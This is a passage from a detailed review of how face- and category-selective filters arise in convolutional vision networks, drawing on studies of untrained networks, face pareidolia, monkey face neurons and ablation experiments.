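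The missing faces may not be the only reason for the weaker preference, because the network was also trained on half as many images and fewer labels. A third network, trained on an equally reduced set that still contained faces, would have separated these effects. The screening also removed the faces of primates but kept those of dogs, cats and other animals, so the network was still trained on many images with two eyes above a nose. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network can build a representation of faces from features of other things, and animal heads are an obvious source of such features.

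The network trained without faces had weaker face filters but was slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-18, which correctly identified 65.3 per cent of the pictures of people after training without faces and 59.8 per cent after ordinary training. They suggest that training on faces makes a network's responses to different faces more alike, which helps it separate faces from objects but makes it worse at telling individuals apart.

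Yang and colleagues also tested how covering or blurring the faces in ImageNet affects later classification of face attributes. Networks pre-trained on the altered images did about as well as networks pre-trained on the originals. But the researchers fine-tuned every network on face photographs before testing it, which changes the weights, so the result is only weak evidence of which filters the networks had beforehand.

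### Random weights

A preference for faces can also exist before training starts. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and tested it with greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, 200 of each. They matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit (one position in one filter's map) as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other classes (p < 0.001 in a rank-sum test, uncorrected).

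Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.58 per cent) passed, with a standard deviation of 63 units. Hardly any units passed in the first two layers. Lu and Wang reported about 2 per cent for a trained ResNet-50, but they used a different criterion.

If a unit has no preference between faces and some other class, it passes with a probability of at most 0.0005, because half of the 0.001 covers differences in the wrong direction. At most about 22 units in the layer would then pass by chance. The lack of a correction therefore doesn't explain the result, and the units must be responding to real differences between the pictures.

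Baek and colleagues checked several explanations:

- Parts of faces: the units responded less to scrambled faces, and to "texforms" that keep the texture of a face but not its layout, than to intact faces. Scrambled faces were among the pictures used to choose the units, so a weaker response to them is partly built in. The texforms are a fairer test.
- Particular pictures: the units also preferred faces from four sets that had played no part in choosing them, including computer-generated faces.
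- Particular weights: the number of face-selective units barely changed when the spread of the random weights varied from 5 to 200 per cent of the standard value.

*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, an earlier conference abstract from the same group (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), reports similar units in an AlexNet with randomly permuted weights. The comparison used 15 non-face classes.

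Untrained networks can have units selective for classes other than faces. Among the units that Baek and colleagues analysed in more detail, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. When they tested untrained networks with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found selective units for 39 of them, including gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose pictures produced more similar responses tended to have more selective units. Faces and gazanias both have a simple layout that varies little from picture to picture, and a network can respond to that layout without training.

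Baek and colleagues then trained AlexNet on different sets of images and repeated the test on ten networks of each kind.

| Training | Face-selective units, all ten networks | Selectivity compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| 500 ImageNet labels without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet plus a face label | 3,585 | Higher |

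The result for images without faces agrees with Xu and colleagues, who also found that some selectivity remained but was weaker. It also raises the possibility that the remaining preference comes from the random initial weights rather than from a combination of other animals' features. Testing the networks before training could have distinguished these explanations, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

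Training on ordinary ImageNet, which has more than 200,000 pictures with faces but no face label, left the network with fewer face-selective units than it had before training, and their selectivity was weaker on average. Selectivity rose only when a face label was added, and part of that increase may come from familiarity, because the added training pictures were the study's own face images.

### Why studies of untrained networks disagree

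Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, report nearly the opposite. They applied a standard localizer from human brain imaging to 35 network models. All the pre-trained models had robust category-selective units, and the untrained ones didn't. Their conference abstract doesn't define "robust" or name the models, so why the two studies differ is uncertain, though several explanations are plausible.

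One difference between studies is how strong a preference they require. With 200 pictures per class, a unit can pass Baek and colleagues' test if it responds more strongly to the face in about 60 per cent of pairs of a face and a non-face image. If responses are normally distributed, this is a d′ of about 0.34, roughly half Lado and Dobs's cut-off of 0.65. A study that required a strong preference could reject most of the units that pass this test.

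This explanation is hard to reconcile with Baek and colleagues' finding that ordinary ImageNet training lowered average selectivity, because a stricter cut-off should then reject even more units in the trained networks. Both findings can hold only if training makes a few units much more selective and the rest less selective. This is plausible because the most selective filter in Xu and colleagues' ordinary AlexNet responded 6.66 times as strongly to faces as to the second-highest category.

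The comparison classes may also matter. Baek and colleagues adapted their pictures from a brain-imaging localizer, but they compared faces only with hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. A unit has to respond more to faces than to every other class, so adding classes can only shorten the list of face-selective units. The choice of measure probably also matters more in untrained networks, since Lado and Dobs found that their four measures agreed less before training than after. Baek and colleagues' evidence comes only from AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, so it may not carry over to other designs.

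The most important difference for Malakhova's test is the one between units and filters. In the untrained AlexNet, the 250 face-selective units were spread across the 256 filters, with no filter producing a disproportionate number. That is an average of about one face-selective position per filter, out of 169. Each filter applies the same weights at all 169 positions, so a filter that responded to faces as such should prefer them at many positions. A preference confined to one position more likely depends on which part of a centred face falls there.

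Malakhova's score uses only each map's maximum, so a preference at a single position would usually have little effect on it. An untrained network could therefore have hundreds of face-selective units but few or no face-selective filters by her measure. The filters that Xu and colleagues found, however, preferred faces even when the response was averaged over the whole map. Running Malakhova's test on a VGG16 with random weights, the control her demonstration lacked, would settle whether an untrained network has face-selective filters by her measure, and would take very little computing time.

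## Responding to a class or to visual features that accompany it

A filter may have a high activation share for cars, get the same score on new photographs, and have no counterpart in a network with random weights, yet respond only to a visual feature that tends to accompany cars. Sorting photographs by what they show also sorts them by every visual feature that tends to accompany it, so responses that follow the sorting don't establish that the filter represents what the photographs show.

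People usually photograph cars on roads. Suppose every car photograph in a test with four equal classes includes grey asphalt, and a filter responds to grey, grainy texture. After subtracting the minimum, the filter averages 8 for cars and 1 for each of the other classes, so its car share is 8/11, or 0.73. Shuffling the labels gives a low p-value, because the responses are related to the labels. New photographs from the same source give the same score, because those cars are on asphalt too. Only different kinds of picture can show that the filter responds to the asphalt rather than the cars. If the cars are on grass, their average falls to 1 and their share to 0.25, which is chance level. If the test keeps the original cars and adds a fifth class of empty roads, cars and roads each get 8/19, or 0.42.

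Training can easily produce a filter that responds to visual features accompanying a class rather than to the class itself because, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note, the image patches that help distinguish the labels need not correspond to meaningful parts of objects.

A response that followed meaning alone would ignore appearance. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* gives the example of a hypothetical "tennis neuron" that responds to a racket and a ball but not to a lemon, although the lemon looks more like the ball than the racket does. A good test of meaning therefore needs class members that look different from one another, and non-members that look like members. Such a test is difficult with faces because they nearly all look alike, with two eyes above a nose and a mouth.

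### Comparison classes

A high score for faces shows that the filter responds to something more common or more pronounced in the face pictures than in the other pictures. The features that could explain the score depend on what those other pictures show.

| Faces compared with | Features that could still produce a preference for faces |
|---|---|
| Cars | Curved outlines, skin colours, hair, indoor lighting |
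| Animal heads | Bare skin, human hairstyles, collars and glasses |
| Clocks, fruit and other round objects | Eyes, mouths, hair, skin texture |
| Scrambled faces | Unbroken outlines, the arrangement of the parts |

A filter that responds to rounded shapes could seem highly selective for a class of round objects when tested against cars, but not at all selective when tested against fruit. The size of a real class preference also depends on the comparison images. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone recorded from face-selective sites in two monkeys for *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*. In the first monkey, the mean-difference index averaged 0.63 for faces against non-face images and 0.77 for faces against bodies, which means responses to faces were about 4.4 and 7.7 times as strong. In the second monkey, the index was 0.64 against non-face images and 0.60 against bodies, so the preference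 was slightly smaller against bodies instead of larger.

One solution is to match the classes on the visual features that might mislead. Verosky and Cheung (2024) did this for animals and objects in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*. They used greyscale pictures and software that equalised the pictures' low-level visual properties. Each class included both round and elongated things, so a filter for roundness would not help to tell the classes apart. Two versions of ResNet-50 with different pre-training still distinguished animals from objects with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. Their layers grouped the pictures by shape first and by category only towards the end.

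So these networks don't depend on overall shape to recognise an animal, but they may still depend on eyes, fur or legs, which the matching left in place. When Verosky and Cheung filtered the pictures to keep only the coarse or only the fine detail, accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. The filtered pictures still showed animals and objects, which suggests the networks were using fairly particular visual features.

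### Scrambled images

Many studies, including Lu and Wang's, use scrambled pictures as a control. Cutting a picture into tiles and shuffling them keeps the same pixels, so the scrambled version has the same colours and overall brightness and contrast. It also keeps any texture finer than a tile. A filter that prefers intact faces to scrambled ones can't be responding to any of these features alone.

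However, scrambling changes more than the arrangement of a face's parts. Small tiles cut through the eyes and mouth, so a weaker response may come from damage to the parts rather than the loss of their arrangement. Shuffling the tiles also adds straight edges where they meet, and a filter for edges may respond more strongly to these. A filter that responds to any unbroken outline will respond more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, but the same will be true of cars. The result is evidence about faces in particular only if scrambling reduces the response to faces more than the response to other objects.

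Larger tiles keep more features intact. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, cut pictures into quarters, which left features such as eyes recognisable but removed the overall layout of a face. This would work less well for most of VGG16. Its input is 224 pixels wide, so each quarter is 112 pixels wide, but a filter at the end of block 4 responds to patches only 92 pixels wide. Any such patch that lies within a quarter survives the shuffling, and moving it makes almost no difference to Malakhova's score, which uses the largest response wherever it occurs. Responses cover more than a quarter of the picture only in block 5 and the fully connected layers, and even there a small face in one corner would survive.

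### Objects that look like faces

Face-like objects are the hardest comparison class, because it isn't obvious whether a face filter should respond to them. People see a face in a bell pepper while knowing it is a pepper, an illusion called face pareidolia. A filter's response to the pepper is a false alarm if the goal is to find photographs of people, but a model of human vision would be incomplete without it.

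Malakhova made face-like objects a separate class, so a strong response to them lowers a filter's face share. A filter that responds equally to faces and face-like objects and to nothing else has a face share of 0.5, as does a filter that responds three times as strongly to faces as to each of the other classes. The first may well respond to the layout of a face and the second may not, but only their shares for the other classes distinguish them.

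Her test also lacked ordinary versions of the same objects. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, paired each illusory face with a similar object of the same kind that didn't look like a face, such as a face-like pepper with an ordinary one. Any difference in response within a pair is then more likely to come from the face-like appearance. Without such pairs, a filter that scores high for face-like objects may be responding to kitchenware or the fronts of buildings.

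Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used these pictures (32 illusory faces, 32 matched objects and 32 human faces) to test five networks with the VGG16 design. The networks differed in what they had learned to do with 423 kinds of object from ImageNet and photographs of 1,714 people. For each layer, Gupta and Dobs proceeded as follows:

1. Record the responses of the whole layer to each picture.
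2. For every pair of pictures, calculate how different the two patterns of response are (1 minus their correlation).
3. Compare these differences with two ideal patterns. In one, illusory faces are the same as real faces and different from objects. In the other, they are the same as objects and different from real faces.
4. Calculate the rank correlation with each ideal pattern while holding the other constant.

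The table gives the highest correlation with each pattern. Layers 1 to 13 are convolutional, and 14 and 15 are fully connected.

| Training | Illusory faces grouped with real faces | Illusory faces grouped with objects |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 0.31 (layer 13) | 0.43 (layer 13) |
| Naming objects and identifying people | 0.25 (layer 14) | 0.36 (layer 13) |
| Identifying people | 0.12 (layer 2) | 0.58 (layer 13) |
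| Identifying people, with one label for all objects | 0.13 (layer 2) | 0.55 (layer 14) |

The fifth network was trained to classify objects, with one label for all faces. It represented illusory faces similarly to real ones in every layer except the last. Training to classify objects seems to make a network represent face-like objects somewhat like faces, while training only to identify people seems to make it separate the two. This fits the finding in *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) that a leading face detector trained on photographs of human faces detects illusory faces poorly, even with a relaxed threshold.

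The network trained only to name objects is the closest to Malakhova's, since it had no face label but had seen faces in its training pictures. Gupta and Dobs covered parts of the illusory-face pictures and measured how this affected whether each network classified them as faces or objects. In the network that both named objects and identified people, 72 per cent of the pixels in the eye regions supported the answer "face". In the network that only named objects, 42 per cent supported "face" and 56 per cent supported "object". That network relied instead on the mouth region, where 64 per cent supported "face" and 37 per cent "object". So it could group illusory faces with real ones while hardly using the eyes, which most people would regard as the most face-like part.

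The pictures weren't matched for brightness or contrast, and the similarity between illusory and real faces shrank when Gupta and Dobs controlled for simple visual features. They also analysed whole layers, so their results don't show whether any single filter responds to both.

Recordings from single sites in the brain can be compared more directly with a test of filters. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, a study of 44 people with electrodes in the brain, found 753 contacts that responded selectively to human faces. Only 162 of them (21.5 per cent) were also selective for face-like objects. Some of the rest probably responded to these objects too weakly to count as selective.

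Sharma and colleagues recorded from eight monkeys to find out why such sites respond. The more strongly a site preferred faces to objects, the more it tended to prefer face-like objects to matched ordinary ones (with correlations of 0.70 and 0.61 in two brain areas). But people's ratings of how face-like each object looked explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation in a typical face-selective site's responses. The preference also remained when the pictures were cut into quarters and shuffled, and it came mainly from the quarters with the "eyes", which on their own are just parts of objects. The same shuffling made the faces much harder for people to see, so the monkeys' cells and the human observers distinguished the same set of pictures for different reasons.

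### Images that excite face neurons without looking like faces

Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether "face neurons" respond to faces or to features that faces happen to have. These neurons also respond to clocks and round fruit, but less strongly than to faces, so those responses never settled the question. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) sought more decisive evidence in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* by looking for pictures that excite a face neuron as much as a face does but don't look like faces.

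One study used an algorithm that starts with noise, generates a set of pictures, measures how strongly a monkey's neuron fires at each, varies the pictures that drew the strongest responses, and repeats. The study classed a neuron as a face neuron if its mean-difference index was above 0.5, which means it responded at least three times as strongly to faces as to objects. The resulting pictures excited these neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did, though one neuron averaged 26 spikes per second for human faces and 64 for its own synthetic pictures.

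Bardon and colleagues then showed people recruited online 39 pictures made for face neurons and 47 made for other neurons. They also used the generator to redraw photographs of faces, as a control for its unrealistic style.

| Pictures | Viewers who said there was a face (per cent) | Average rating as a face, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94 | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84 | 3.1 |
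| Made for face neurons | 19 | 1.6 |
| Made for other neurons | 11 | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5 | 1.2 |

Most viewers recognised the redrawn faces, so the style can't explain why so few saw faces in the pictures made for face neurons. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces rather than to faces as a category. They acknowledge that the neurons were from monkeys and the viewers were human, and that a whole population of neurons might represent the category even if no single neuron does.

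Their standard is very demanding, however. An ImageNet network classifies one unrecognisable picture as a bell pepper, and by this standard that picture would disqualify even the network's own output for peppers. If one odd picture is enough to disqualify a filter, probably nothing in such a network represents a category. On natural photographs, the face neurons' firing rates correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.44 on average), and the correlation persisted even among photographs of objects. A neuron's response can therefore be useful for identifying faces in ordinary photographs even if it is unreliable for other images.

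Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, reached a similar conclusion without synthetic pictures. They recorded responses to hundreds of objects in and around the face areas of monkeys' brains. A neuron's pattern of weak and moderate responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape didn't account for this relationship, but features from networks trained on general objects did. This implies that at least part of what such a neuron responds to also occurs in non-faces. The same analysis would be easy to run on VGG16's filters.

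The most recent evidence supports both sides, but at different stages of the cells' response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that for roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, monkeys' face cells respond to faces and objects according to the same features. For faces, the cells then switch, in less than 20 milliseconds, to a different set of features that helps to tell individuals apart. The switch is weaker for face-like objects and absent for other objects. VGG16 passes an image through its layers once, with fixed weights, so it has no such second stage. Vinken and colleagues' account therefore probably fits filters better than the brain.

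### What "face-selective" was meant to claim

Some neuroscientists would say that much of this argues against a claim few people made. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* describes face cells simply as cells that respond much more to faces than to other things, and lists the changes they tolerate, including those in position, size, contrast and lighting. *Functional organization and visual representations of human ventral lateral prefrontal cortex* treats a strong response to faces, with little or no response to common objects, scrambled faces and coloured shapes, as evidence that a neuron is category-selective. On this view, "category-selective" means only that a cell has a consistent preference across varied examples, and every such preference must depend on visual features, since an eye or a network receives nothing else.

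This is a reasonable definition, and a synthetic picture that excites a face cell doesn't contradict it. But a filter with a high activation share may not have a consistent enough preference to meet it. The definition also doesn't justify predicting how a filter will respond to kinds of pictures that weren't in the test. Someone who uses a "car filter" to count cars in a field relies on such a prediction, which would fail for the asphalt filter because it would miss every car.

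The features that predict category selectivity may differ between brains and networks. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) measured three people's brain responses to pictures from hundreds of object categories. They used the same score to rank the categories by how selectively the brain and the later layers of networks responded to each. The two rankings agreed only moderately, consistent with the mismatches that Dipani and Ratan Murty reported. Van Dyck and Dobs then tested which properties of objects, derived from people's behaviour, predicted the rankings. A few properties, mostly semantic, were enough to predict the brain's ranking, while predicting the networks' ranking took more properties, most of them visual.

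This conference abstract suggests that when a network has many filters selective for a class, the class is more likely to have a distinctive appearance than a distinctive meaning to explain it. However, the abstract gives no figures for the size of the difference, and it covers which categories produce selective responses, not what any one filter responds to.

### Selective filters as a measure of visual complexity

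Malakhova proposes a use for the test that depends on appearance rather than meaning. She reasons that if a class has many selective filters in the low layers, simple features are enough to distinguish it. Researchers could therefore compare filter counts to choose sets of pictures with similar visual complexity, which experiments on vision often require.

The proposal assumes that filters in low layers respond to simpler features than filters in high layers, which is broadly true of VGG16. It also assumes that the counts reflect the class rather than the particular photographs. Asphalt, a studio background or a photographer's colour filter could each raise the count of selective filters in the low layers without making cars or faces any simpler.

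The most doubtful assumption is that the number of filters selective for a class depends only on that class. If a test compares horizontal stripes with vertical stripes, both very simple pictures, the first layers will have many filters selective for one or the other. If both classes consist of similar horizontal stripes, no filter will prefer either, although the pictures are just as simple. A low count can therefore mean that a class is complex or that another class in the test has the same simple features. If trucks replaced dogs in Malakhova's test, the count for cars would probably fall, even though cars would be no more complex than before.

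Verosky and Cheung's results add to the doubt. Their networks grouped animals together from the early layers onwards but objects only in the late layers, even though the pictures had similar shapes and image statistics. If early grouping indicated visual simplicity, the animals would have to be simpler than the objects, which seems unlikely. But this evidence concerns patterns across whole layers rather than counts of filters.

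The proposal would be fairly easy to test. One could make artificial pictures of known complexity, from single stripes to elaborate patterns, and check whether the counts track that complexity. For photographs, the counts should agree with people's ratings of complexity across many classes, and should change little with new photographs of each class or different comparison classes. The stripes suggest that changing the comparison classes would in fact change the counts substantially.

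Researchers could still use the counts to check whether two sets of pictures differ in simple ways. If many low-layer filters respond more strongly to one set than the other, the sets differ in colour, contrast, edges or another basic feature, and a researcher who wants to study the effect of meaning should choose better-matched pictures. Malakhova found many selective filters in the lower layers with pictures of cars and face-like objects, so those pictures would probably need replacing.

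## Whether the network uses its selective filters

Malakhova's test records how a filter responds to pictures, but not what later layers do with the response. Activation share, p-values and d′ all describe a correlation between a filter's responses and a class, so they would be the same if the next layer ignored the filter. Testing whether the network uses the filter requires changing the filter's response and checking whether the network's output changes.

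### Ablation

The usual way to do this is ablation, also called lesioning, which means silencing chosen filters and measuring what the network can no longer do. For a set of dog filters, the test could run as follows:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on each class, using images that played no part in choosing the filters.
2. Set every number in the chosen filters' activation maps to zero, for every image, and leave all the weights unchanged.
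3. Measure the accuracy on each class again.
4. Restore the filters, silence the same number of randomly chosen filters in the same layers, and measure once more. Repeat this with many random choices.

Suppose silencing 20 dog filters lowers accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent on dogs and from 75 to 72 per cent on other classes, while silencing 20 random filters lowers it from 80 to 76 per cent on dogs and from 75 to 71 per cent on other classes. Accuracy on dogs falls 26 points more than it does with random filters, and accuracy on other classes falls one point less, so the damage is specific to dogs. If silencing random filters had also lowered accuracy on dogs by 30 points, the test would have shown only that accuracy on dogs is easy to disrupt. The random filters have to come from the same layers as the dog filters because the damage depends heavily on depth. In all three networks Morcos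 and colleagues tested, ablation did more damage in early layers than in later ones.

Morcos and colleagues also tried silencing filters by replacing each number in a map with its average over the training images instead of zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this did more damage than using zero, possibly because many filters give zero for most images. A filter that gives 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest has an average of 1, a value that the later layers never received from it in training.

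A response of zero can also be abnormal, because some filters rarely give it, and silencing many filters at once can produce a combination of responses that no real picture would. Accuracy may then fall because the later layers receive unfamiliar input rather than because they lack information about the class. Silencing random filters only partly controls for this, because their normal responses may be closer to or further from zero than those of the chosen filters.

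Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two filters respond to dogs and the later layers need only one, silencing either one changes nothing, although the network uses both. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, give this as a reason to distrust ablations of single filters. They cite Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), who found no benefit from selectivity when they removed units one at a time, but signs of a benefit when they removed more and more units together. A small drop in accuracy after silencing one filter is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

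### Damage to overall accuracy

The best-known evidence against the importance of selective filters comes from Morcos and colleagues. They tested a fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They silenced one filter at a time, or one node in the fully connected network, and measured the increase in the network's error over all the test images. They compared this increase with the filter's mean-difference index.

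On MNIST, the rank correlation between a node's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, and silencing many of the highly selective nodes did little damage. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so silencing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, silencing a highly selective filter did no more damage than silencing an unselective one. Part of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 probably reflects depth, since selectivity rose in deeper layers while damage fell. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship.

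A filter's selectivity apparently does not predict how much damage deleting it will do, but the sum of the absolute values of its weights is a fairly good guide. People who shrink networks often use this sum to choose which filters to delete. Morcos and colleagues found that the sum was unrelated to selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses during training, made filters less selective but more informative about the classes, and made networks withstand ablation better. VGG16 predates batch normalisation and doesn't use it, so it may have more selective filters than a ResNet-50 for a reason unrelated to faces or dogs.

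However, measuring damage over all the classes is biased against selective filters. Suppose a filter responds to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the network can't recognise that class without it. If the network used to recognise 76 per cent of the pictures in the class, silencing the filter lowers overall accuracy by only 0.076 of a percentage point. If silencing another filter, which responds a little to everything, lowers accuracy on every class by one point, the overall damage is 13 times as great. The bias is smaller on CIFAR-10, where losing a class that the network recognised 90 per cent of the time would lower overall accuracy by 9 points. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore harder to dismiss than the ImageNet one.

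### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. They confirmed that removing one unit does not significantly reduce overall accuracy, but found that it significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. The two groups' results are compatible because overall accuracy and accuracy on one class are different measurements.

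The difference can be large because other classes may gain accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos note, in discussing this study, that these gains can leave overall accuracy unchanged. For example, overall accuracy stays the same if one class loses 50 points and five others gain 10 each. Other classes can gain because a filter that adds to the evidence for "dog" will sometimes do so for a picture of a cat, and without that filter the network may label the cat correctly.

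Leavitt and Morcos also point out that the class that lost accuracy when a unit was silenced wasn't always the one the unit was selective for. A filter for fur might respond most strongly to huskies, which the network can also recognise by their ears and faces, and less strongly to another animal that it can recognise only by its fur. Silencing the filter would then reduce accuracy more for the other animal. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a similar mixture, with some units mattering for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

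For each kind of scene, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* identified the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class, then silenced a small group of them together. The network lost most of its ability to recognise the class, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that a network can depend on a few filters for a class. But the researchers chose the units by the effect of removing them, so the result doesn't show that a test of responses would have found the same ones.

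The same reservation applies to the VGG16 trained on both faces and objects. Dobs and others used ablation in 2022 to separate its face filters from its object filters. Lado and Dobs later found that the network's selectivity and ablation rankings were only weakly correlated, which suggests that Malakhova's test would pick out a rather different set of filters.

### Classes without an output label

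Ablation is harder to apply to faces in an ordinary VGG16. The network has no label for faces, so we can't test whether removing a filter lowers its accuracy on them.

Using the filters can mean that they help the network assign the labels it does have. Yang and colleagues found faces in nearly every "bridegroom" picture and almost no "rock beauty" pictures. If the network uses its face filters this way, silencing them should hurt its performance on "bridegroom" much more than on "rock beauty".

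Using the filters can also mean that they supply information about faces to a new readout, a classifier trained on the responses of a late layer. Silencing the filters and testing the classifier again shows how far it depends on them, though the original network may never have used that information. The classifier has to stay unchanged after the ablation, because retraining can give more weight to other filters that carry the same information. The test then measures whether the silenced filters are replaceable.

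Prince, Alvarez and Konkle combined the two approaches in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's pictures without labels. The training method, Barlow Twins, alters each picture in two ways and adjusts the weights so that the network gives both versions similar outputs. Prince and colleagues used a brain-imaging localizer to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words in every layer. They then trained a linear classifier on the last hidden layer to assign ImageNet's 1,000 labels, with a penalty that pushed 85.4 per cent of the classifier's weights almost to zero. The classifier's top five guesses included the correct label for 61.5 per cent of images.

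Next they silenced one group of selective units at a time, in all the layers at once, and measured the change for each label.

| Silenced units | Labels that lost the most accuracy |
|---|---|
| Faces | Several dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
| Bodies | Animals, clothing |
| Scenes | Some kinds of place, large objects |
| Words | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

When Prince and colleagues silenced the face units, the ten worst-affected labels lost an average of 53.2 percentage points. The same ten labels gained 2.4 points when they silenced the scene units instead. They used separate images to pick the ten labels and to measure the loss, so luck in the selection can't explain the size of the effect, although the ten worst of 1,000 labels are not typical. Across all the labels, the losses from silencing one group of units were almost unrelated to the losses from silencing another,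 with an average correlation of 0.02. Silencing equal numbers of random units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between labels.

The results for dog breeds suggest that the name "face units" may be misleading. The localizer's only object pictures were of cars and guitars, and it had no class for animals, so a unit that responded as strongly to dogs as to people could still count as face-selective. Malakhova's test had a separate class for dogs, which would lower such a unit's face share. In this network, units that prefer human faces to cars seem to be especially important for telling dogs apart. The losses for "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures often contain people, suggest that these units also help with human faces.

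These results give some support to the assumption behind Malakhova's test, that a strong response indicates a useful filter. For each group of units, Prince and colleagues compared how strongly each label's pictures activated the units with how the label's accuracy changed when the units were silenced. The correlation averaged −0.57, so labels with stronger responses tended to lose more accuracy, and the strength of the response accounted for about a third of the variation. When they silenced the face units in only the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply relative to its response to the other classes. The face units in later layers therefore depend partly on those in earlier ones.

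These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, who silenced one filter at a time and measured the error over all classes. Prince and colleagues silenced large groups and measured each label separately. In the first fully connected layer, the four groups together made up 35.7 per cent of the units. Each unit was also a single position in an activation map, so silencing it left the rest of its filter working. The experiment shows that a network can depend on its face-selective units as a group, but it gives no evidence that any one filter is essential. It also doesn't establish how general the effect is. Dipani and Ratan Murty found selective units in all their pre-trained models, but reported only that the units exist.

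### Training a network without selective filters

An ablation removes filters from a network whose other weights have adapted to them. It can't show whether the network needed selective filters in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos investigated this by changing the quantity that training minimises, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

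Selectivity here is each filter's mean-difference index for its preferred class, averaged over the filters in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The table gives the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Training images | Average index | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
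|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | Not significant |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | About −2 |
| Similar to VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | −0.5 |
| Similar to VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | About −1 |

An index of 0.35 means that a filter responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, and 0.22 means about 1.6 times. Reducing the index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised ResNet18's accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent, and ResNet50 gained more than one point on the same images. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly even with the smallest reward that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and it fell to about 25 per cent with a large one (α = 5).

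A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of filters, where the index for single filters wouldn't measure it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity had fallen too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed much the same whatever the penalty. That exception isn't surprising, because a network has to separate the classes by the time it labels them.

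So a network can learn to classify images with much less selective filters, sometimes with better results. But an ordinary VGG16 may still use its selective filters, because a network trained under the penalty may have learned a different solution. The penalty also applied only to labeled classes, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about a preference for faces.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* partly explains why ordinary training produces so many selective filters, even if networks can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through all the training images. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block.

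The early rise in selectivity mattered for accuracy. When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalised selectivity (α = −20) in the early and middle layers from the start, accuracy was lower for the rest of training. The same penalty barely reduced accuracy when it began at the fifth epoch, and it made little difference even when it began after the first. Rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs did not improve accuracy.

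Ranadive and colleagues also silenced filters at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, but silencing random filters did even more damage at every stage. They conclude that the selective filters in these layers of a finished network are mostly left over from early training. They again measured overall accuracy, so some of these filters may still matter for one or two classes.

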